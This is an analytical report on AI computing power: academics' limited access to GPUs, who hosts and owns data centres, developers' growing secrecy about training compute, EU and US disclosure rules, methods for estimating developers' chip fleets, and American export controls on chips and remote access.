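*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. For a single experiment, they could typically use four GPUs for a few days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines.

That sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, but a study of published papers had a similar result. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 conference papers on large general-purpose models. Among the roughly one in six that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was also four.

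The A100 is the Nvidia chip that appears most often in those papers. Four of them can do about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation. The training run for GPT-6 Astra used about 730,000 times as much, which would take those four chips about 60,000 years.

Groups that can't train large models can still train small ones. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and calculated that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion weights, in 18 days. The original run used 64 GPUs for three days, or nearly three times as many GPU-days. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 in 2024. One with eight cost less than $200,000 to buy, excluding electricity and staff, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

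Better-funded universities also get most of the shared capacity. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at America's top tier of research universities made up 71% of the users of shared national machines from 2014 to 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

The obstacle for a small company is money. Investors might well pay for the illustrative run in the first section, but a run on Astra's scale would cost about $1.3 billion in rent, not counting the preliminary experiments. Some young companies, including China's Moonshot and MiniMax, do train notable models, but they have raised far more than an ordinary start-up.

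### Hosting chips and controlling them

Few countries have AI chips that the public can rent locally from a large cloud company. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu checked where nine such companies offer them. The nine, three each from the United States, China and Europe, hold about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) had AI chips, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had some chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips for inference. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

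The United States has far more AI computing capacity than the rest of the world combined, but this count puts it slightly behind the European Union, with 26 AI-equipped regions to the EU's 27, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the method, acknowledges that the count records which chips are available but not how many. The census also leaves out private sites such as SpaceX's, government machines and small local clouds. It is good evidence of which countries the big clouds don't serve, but a poor way to compare the others.

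A country that hosts a data center gets some investment and jobs, faster responses for local users, and legal authority over the site. In return it has to supply electricity, water and land, but it does not get the use of the chips. A Brazilian university still has to rent them from the cloud company, and a university in a country with no data centers can rent the same chips over the internet if it has the money and no export rule forbids it.

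Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of "compute sovereignty": where a data centre is located, which country its owner is from, and which country's firms designed its chips. A country can have data centres on its soil that foreign companies own and that run on foreign-designed chips. In the census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres on their own soil that were owned by their own companies.

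*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the investment. Among projects described as AI-related, the American share of investment was 56%. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total investment. An American operator abroad has to obey American law as well as the host country's, and American law can require it to hand over data stored in another country.

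### What outsiders cannot repeat or study

Researchers can learn whether a model's ability comes from its data, design or size by training it again with only one of these changed. Only a few companies can do that with a frontier model. Outsiders usually lack both the chips and the training code, which developers withheld for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Mistakes can then last longer. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Researchers at first credited its success mainly to the way it compared matching and mismatched pairs, but more careful experiments later showed that this technique mattered less than they had thought. In the meantime, other groups built on the wrong explanation.

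Besiroglu and colleagues found that companies are also less likely to release the code outsiders would need. In 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, all-academic teams released their code 81% of the time. Using a statistical model, they estimated that an all-company team would do so about 49% of the time. With so few papers, the real difference could be much smaller or larger.

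They also argue that companies' models get less criticism when academics can't build comparable ones, because an academic with a secure job can publish an embarrassing result more safely than an employee can. They point to a Google researcher who reportedly lost her job over a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models; Google said she had resigned. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how many flaws go unnoticed because outsiders lack chips.

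Evidence on neglected questions is similarly thin. Besiroglu and colleagues searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". In a typical subfield, a 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. Academics therefore seem to be retreating from compute-heavy topics, but the word list is crude and includes general words such as "days" and "million".

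It is debatable which questions go unstudied as a result. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest neglected tropical diseases, climate change and languages with little commercial value, all of which offer companies a weak return, but they do not count projects that failed for lack of chips. In at least one large counterexample, the BigScience collaboration trained BLOOM, an openly licensed multilingual model, on a publicly granted supercomputer. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes this approach as an alternative to both company and state control, though it depended on a government providing the compute.

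Many researchers instead rely on companies for chips or for access to models. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that free cloud credits may steer researchers towards topics that suit the donor's platform and make their results harder to reproduce. A developer can also change or withdraw a model halfway through a study, and the developer's terms of service may restrict what researchers can test. Researchers who will need access again have a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

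None of this proves that the findings are biased. In Hao and colleagues' data, about a thousand papers named a type of funder. Of these, 29% had corporate money and 85% had government money, and some had both. A proper test would compare what company-supported and independent researchers conclude about the same question, as medical researchers have done with drug trials.

### How much research needs a large training run?

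Most published research on language models doesn't involve training one from scratch. In Hao and colleagues' sample, 49% of the papers studied how finished models behave or run, 36% adapted existing models, and only 13% dealt with pretraining, the main training run on raw data. The most commonly used models were Meta's open-weight Llama models. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model's weights and retrain it cheaply for a new task, but they can do neither with a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

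These percentages don't show how much pretraining the researchers would do with more chips, because people tend to plan studies they have the resources to run. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster at three out of five or lower. Outsiders who use open weights also depend on companies' willingness to keep releasing them.

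More chips do not reliably make research more influential. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the 20% with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the total computing capability each year but only 27–32% of the citations. Ten times as much hardware was associated with a citation ranking about 3.5 percentile points higher.

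This is good evidence that papers testing a clever idea on a few GPUs can still attract readers. We can infer little from it about frontier training, because even in 2025 only 12% of the papers that reported a GPU count used more than eight. It also leaves out experiments that nobody could afford to run and work that the leading developers kept secret.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 researchers for a 2023 report, and more of them named talent than compute as an important factor in their projects. Frontier training runs have grown enormously since then.

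Some safety research needs especially little compute. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour, can work on an open-weight model that is already trained. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes, so it fits on a single 80-gigabyte A100. But only the developer of a much larger closed model can check whether the results also hold for that model.

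### Cheaper algorithms and scattered chips

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount halves about every eight months, so matching an old result takes one-eighth as much compute after two years. But Allen and Taufer report that the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months, a 28-fold increase over two years, and the largest developers use the better methods too. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can therefore build better models every year while falling further behind the largest developers.

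Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits the way the institute selected and cleaned its data. Training compute also depends on the amount of training text, so the model didn't necessarily use 90 times less compute. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and the institute has far more chips than a typical university department.

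Other groups have tried to pool chips in different places over the ordinary internet, which is far too slow for the chips to exchange corrections after every step. So each participant trains a separate copy of the model for many steps. The participants then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, merge them and repeat the process. Because the chips are in different places, a regulator has no single site to inspect.

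The largest run of this kind published by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula in the first section. GPT-6 Astra used roughly 2,000 times as much. Taking part also requires powerful hardware, since the weights alone fill 144 gigabytes, six times the memory of the desktop GPU popular with academics.

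INTELLECT-1, an earlier run from November 2024, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute 16 months later, which is close to the growth rate of notable models in general. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the gap is closing.

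## What must be disclosed about compute, and to whom?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires companies to tell the public how many AI chips they own or rent, or how much computation they used to train a model. Researchers who can't train a large model could still learn something from knowing how much computation it took, but they have no legal right to that information. An EU regulator can get some of this information, and publicly traded companies report their spending to investors.

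| Information | What the public can see | What a regulator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips a company owns | Occasional company statements and outside estimates | No routine report |
| Capacity a company rents | The cost of large contracts, if the company has filed to sell shares | The SEC can ask for terms that the company blacked out |
| FLOP used to train a model | Rarely anything for frontier models | The EU receives an estimate for models above 10^25 FLOP |
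| Purpose of each training run | Secret, unless the developer announces it | The EU hears of large models bound for its market, but not of experiments |
| Share of compute spent on safety | Secret | No rule requires a figure |

### How training compute became a secret

Developers used to publish some of this themselves. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the largest version's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and in 2022 Google reported about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for its PaLM model. But the technical report OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

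Meta kept disclosing training compute for longer, reporting 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. But it published no technical report for its next flagship, Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Some smaller developers have also stopped disclosing compute. Israel's AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

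Some developers have become more open about the size of their whole fleet, which impresses customers and investors. OpenAI has published its electric power capacity for three successive years. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. A million of these chips equal about 660,000 H100s at Epoch AI's conversion rate. These disclosures don't show how much compute went into any particular model.

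### Scores for openness about compute

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other American universities, tracks what developers publish. In the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 100 yes-or-no questions about the flagship models of 13 companies as of May 2025. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers used an AI agent to help search public documents for the other six. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

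Nine of the questions concern compute. They cover the FLOP of the final training run, the total including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, the company that provided it, the energy, carbon and water involved, and how the developer divided its compute among teams. The companies scored:

- **100%:** IBM and Writer
- **44%:** DeepSeek
- **22%:** AI21 Labs and Meta
- **11%:** Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI
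- **0%:** Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI

The average score was 26%. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each scored 11%, or one point out of nine. Nine companies named their compute provider and exactly nine scored above zero, so these four earned their only point by naming their provider. This was easy for them to disclose because they all had their own chips.

Renting doesn't explain the zeros. A developer that rents may not know how much energy or water its supplier's data centre used, but it still gets the index point if it says so and names the supplier. It usually also gets the point if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic could have earned several points this way.

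Companies with small models scored highest. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about training compute for the models estimated to have used the most.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers replaced more than half of the questions, made many stricter and added some secretive companies. A better sign of the decline is that only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

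### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Competition is a real reason to keep some of these figures secret. Suppose the developer of the illustrative model in the first section published both its training compute and the size of its training data. A rival could then turn the formula round to find the number of active parameters:

**4.8 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^11, or 200 billion**

The rival could use that to estimate what it costs to serve customers and guess how far the developer could cut its prices. The rival could learn much less from the FLOP figure alone, because training a small model on a lot of text can take as much compute as training a large one on less.

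Wan and colleagues reply that commercial pressure can't fully explain this, since companies in the same industry score anywhere from 0 to 100%, and conclude that openness is largely a choice. That is fair in general, but IBM had much less to lose by describing a $10 million model than OpenAI would by describing a frontier model. A better reply is that secrecy probably hides more from the public than from competitors. Epoch AI can often estimate a model's compute to within a factor of three from public evidence, and rival laboratories have more experts and hire one another's staff.

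The security argument for withholding compute totals is weaker. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding certain information, yet both describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, and those descriptions would help an attacker more than a FLOP total would. A developer has better grounds for withholding the layout of a data centre or its network.

### What the EU's regulator learns

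The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under the Act's *Article 52 Procedure*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

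The deadline can fall before training begins. The Commission reasons that a developer can predict a large run's total compute because the run requires "the upfront allocation of compute resources" (quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The illustrative model would pass 10^25 FLOP about 18 days into its 90-day run, but its developer would have known this when it reserved the 16,000 chips, so the two weeks would start then.

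A second duty, set out in Annex XI of the EU AI Act, is to record in a model's technical file the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. This duty applies to general-purpose models, including many trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of smaller open-source models may be exempt.

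The developer keeps this file and hands it over only if the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the developer must tell companies that build products on its model. The list includes the number of parameters and information about training data, but not training compute. The public gets a summary of the training data but no information about compute.

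The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to carry "systemic risk", the legal category for models above the threshold. Readers could infer from such a list that most of the models on it were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but not whether a model had barely passed that threshold or, like GPT-6 Astra, had used about 94 times as much compute.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that were on the market before August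 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Regulators need a way to check the FLOP figures that developers report. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two kinds of estimate, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's parameters, much like Epoch AI's. A regulator could make both and compare them with the developer's figure. A large gap would justify further questions, although complex model designs make such estimates harder, according to the report.

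Even an accurate figure leaves out much of what a developer does with its chips. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The notification requirement may therefore not cover experiments that never lead to a product, however much compute they use.

The EU comes closest to asking about safety compute in its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give appropriate resources, including compute, to the people responsible for managing risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Because the measure doesn't specify an amount, a signatory could give its safety staff 2% or 20% of its compute and defend either figure, and the public would not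 necessarily learn which.

### What American law asks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. These laws use compute mainly to determine which developers they cover, and they require little information about compute itself.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Developers that release such a model must publish a report that includes its release date, languages and intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These larger developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, non-public summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require developers to disclose a model's FLOP, the number of chips or who owns them.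 A published report may imply that a model passed 10^26 FLOP, but developers can publish the same kind of report for smaller models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The revenue threshold is the same as California's. The main duties concern safety plans and incidents rather than computing capacity.

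**Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is similar to the other two laws, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might ask for compute records to check whether a model falls under the law. The law does not appear to require the developer to publish those records or give them to the state.

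Federal rules briefly went further. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones, and about their safety test results. It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model.

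The order set the threshold for a cluster at 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. Colossus 1 would easily exceed that today. The reports went to the government rather than the public. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to make them quarterly but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

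### What investors can read

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe its business, its large commitments and its risks. Investors can sue if it leaves out or misstates something important. These rules date from the 1930s and do not mention AI, but the public has learned more about AI compute through them than through any AI law.

SpaceX's May 2026 filing, as Willison quotes it, disclosed that the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Investors thus learned of the training run while it was under way, whereas SB 53 requires a public report on such a model only when the developer releases it.

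Anthropic's filings give the most detailed account of a developer that rents its compute. Its amendment of 10 November put its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, slightly more than it had reported eight days earlier. About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and the last commitments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

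The filings also show that Anthropic buys little outright. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Even if all $482 million had gone on H100s at their release price, it would have bought only about 14,000, while Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million at the end of 2025.

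However, investor law requires companies to disclose their finances, which are only an indirect guide to training. Anthropic had to explain its third-quarter loss, so it disclosed its bill for short-term compute. It did not have to disclose how many FLOP it used to train any Claude model or the share of its research compute that went to safety.

A public company's accounts also reveal less when it has several businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, has published accounts for more than twenty years, but outsiders still don't know what share of its chips DeepMind uses. Companies that raise money privately don't have to publish such accounts. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's spending comes from leaked documents, press reports and its president's testimony.

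### From gigawatts to chips

The estimate of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, which Epoch AI made for the end of 2025, starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI reported. That works out to about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent:

**1,900,000 kilowatts ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 1.1 kilowatts**

Yet an actual H100 needs more than that, because each chip also needs a share of the server's other parts, the network and storage. Newer chips bring the average down:

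| Chip | Power per chip, with its share of other equipment | H100-equivalents per chip | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 1,453 watts |
| GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 826 watts |

If OpenAI had used only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would have supported about 1.3 million of them. With only GB200s, it would have supported the equivalent of 2.3 million. The answer therefore depends on the mix, which OpenAI hasn't published. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added new chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay for installation. Leaving out the oldest chips, that gives about 1.5 chips of the H100 generation for every Blackwell chip, and a simple calculation of:

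1. 1.5 H100s and one GB200 draw about 4,270 watts.
2. Together they equal about 4.03 H100s, so each H100-equivalent needs about 1,060 watts.
3. Dividing 1.9 gigawatts by 1,060 watts gives about 1.79 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's full model gives a slightly lower number. It includes some older A100 chips, which do less computation per watt, and runs the calculation many times with different assumptions. Ninety per cent of its results fall between 1.25 million and 2.19 million, roughly a quarter below and above the median.

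Several things could make the estimate wrong. OpenAI probably rounded its figure to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true capacity could be 0.05 gigawatts higher or lower. Chips could go into use anywhere from six weeks to six months after Nvidia sells them, and a longer delay means fewer Blackwell chips. The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by capacity. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI meant the power for the computing equipment alone, but gives a 10% chance that the figure included cooling and other losses. In that case, the total could be little more than a million.

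Spending offers a second method. Dividing a developer's yearly compute bill by the price of renting one chip for a year, which has 8,760 hours, gives the number of chips:

**chips = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760)**

Epoch AI applies this method to Anthropic at the end of 2024, when the company was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year. At $1.95 an hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000. The range is wide because Epoch AI has to guess both the price and how quickly spending rose during the year.

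The estimates of OpenAI's compute from spending and from power differ by only 6% for the end of 2025. A year earlier they differed by about a third, with 506,000 H100-equivalents from spending and 384,000 from power. The close match for 2025 is reassuring, but given the earlier gap, it may be partly luck.

The methods disagree more about Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI's memo to investors implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but reports of Anthropic's spending put its compute bill at only 42% of OpenAI's. Both could be true if Anthropic paid less for its chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. Evidence from the sites supports the larger estimate. Epoch AI believes that Anthropic was using about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus alone, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s.

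These methods can measure a developer's computing capacity, but not how the developer uses it. A data centre running a safety experiment may draw as much power as one training the next commercial model, and it costs the same to rent.

### Does private ownership cause the secrecy?

Public computing centres often publish details of who uses their machines and for what, which private owners keep to themselves. The US Department of Energy runs a programme that gives researchers time on machines such as Frontier, and every year it lists the winning projects with their lead researcher, purpose and amount of computing time. An equivalent list from Google would show how many chips each DeepMind team received and why.

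A public consortium in Switzerland trained the language model Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula in the first section. That is below the EU's notification threshold, but the public can learn more about Apertus than about much larger models that companies must report to the Commission.

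How much an owner discloses about its compute doesn't depend only on whether the owner is public or private. American nuclear weapons laboratories publish the speed of their supercomputers but keep much of the work done on them secret. China has stopped entering its most powerful machines in the world rankings. Among companies, IBM and Writer answered every compute question in the Transparency Index.

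OpenAI's history is the best evidence that chip ownership isn't the main cause of secrecy about compute. It trained GPT-3 on chips in a Microsoft data centre and published how many FLOP the training took. Three years later it was still using Microsoft's chips, but it kept the figure for GPT-4 secret. ChatGPT had become a commercial success in the meantime and rivals were trying to catch up, so competition explains the change better than ownership does.

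Who owns the chips still affects whether anyone can make an unwilling developer disclose information. A public centre can make publication a condition of using its machines, and a legislature can ask the centre how it spent its budget. A private cloud company has little reason to require publication from a customer, and might lose the customer if it did.

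## How do governments already decide who may buy, rent or supply compute?

Governments already limit who can have AI chips, though they know little about how companies use them. The United States requires licences to export the fastest AI chips to China. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. China has drafted export controls too. A government can also refuse permits for a data centre, or press a developer's suppliers to drop it, as the Pentagon appeared to do to Anthropic in early 2026.

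### When a chip needs an export licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence mainly by their speed. It uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

The H100's score at its 8-bit speed is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its 16-bit speed is half as high, which gives the same score. Exporting a data centre chip to China requires a licence if the chip scores 4,800 or more, as does exporting some slower chips that fit a lot of computation into a small area. The controls also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because American technology goes into designing and making them.

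BIS introduced these controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Since then they have changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licences worldwide |
| August 2025 | The government begins to license the H20 in return for part of the revenue |
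| January 2026 | BIS stops presuming refusal for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and considers each application |
| May 2026 | BIS reminds exporters that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts data centres that supply Chinese companies and requires licences for five more countries |

The January change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Compute Law Blog. The H200 qualifies because its arithmetic speed is the same as the H100's, though its memory is larger and faster. Nvidia's newer GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so its TPP is about 40,000 and it does not qualify. To get approval, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party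 test the chips there, and show that safeguards cover both the customer and remote access.

The government also takes a share of some sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China, and in December President Trump said it would take 25% from sales of the H200. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration imposed a 25% import tariff in January 2026, which applies when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. These payments give the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts on security grounds.

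The US government has also used export controls to bargain. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Six weeks later it suspended the change until November 2026, after trade talks in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. A company planning a data centre several years ahead cannot rely on the rules staying the same.

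Export licensing depends on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to sell these chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is in Malaysia. But after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it became less clear which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report on whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS's guidance of May 2026 ruled out such purchases but let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the guidance did not define "bona fide operators".

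### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia.

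The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls what happens to the chips rather than the rental contract. It applies when a data centre supplies a "significant volume" of compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The duty to get a licence falls on different companies at different times:

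- Before a sale, the exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to such a data centre.
- If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs one, even if it had no part in the original sale.
- A data centre that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million. Dividing by the H100's score shows how small that is:

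**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s**

Just over four of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 racks would reach the threshold. The illustrative training run from the first section, which takes 16,000 H100s about 90 days, would take 758 H100s about five years. A Chinese developer that stays under the threshold therefore can't train a frontier model at one site.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share work over a network as if they were one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, as long as nobody treated them as linked. The rule therefore limits training more than inference, because the company could not easily train one large model across those sites but could run a separate copy of a finished model at each.

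Chip exporters, data centres and chip factories must investigate their customers and check for any indirect Chinese ownership. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media companies. That exemption will be hard to police because a cloud company usually can't see what a customer's programs do, and a company such as Alibaba could use the same chips to recommend products and to train language models.

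The rule may also change who owns chips outside the United States. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply and wait. If BIS is slow or strict, American hyperscalers could gain a larger share of the region's compute.

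The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told the bureau to issue it, according to a BIS press release (2026). It took effect three days after the draft was published, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable", so a court may narrow it. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, which suggests that Congress would support the policy even if a court ruled that BIS lacked the legal authority to issue the rule.

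### What the controls have done so far

Suppliers reacted to the November rule within days. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research company SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and banks paused related loans. SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

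That sum would rent about 200,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour each. The price had fallen 7% since the end of October, and Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The wider slump in AI investment that autumn may have caused part of the fall.

Nvidia had started to limit Chinese rentals before the rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the company set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. A chipmaker that expects new restrictions can impose its own without the public comment or review that a government rule allows.

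The effect on Chinese models is less certain. Unnamed people familiar with Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, told The Business Times that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That is the worst case, and Moonshot could still get a licence, use sites below the threshold or find chips in China.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The source said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Since both measures arrived at about the same time, a later slowdown won't show how much the chip rule achieved on its own. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models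 may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months and lists both causes.

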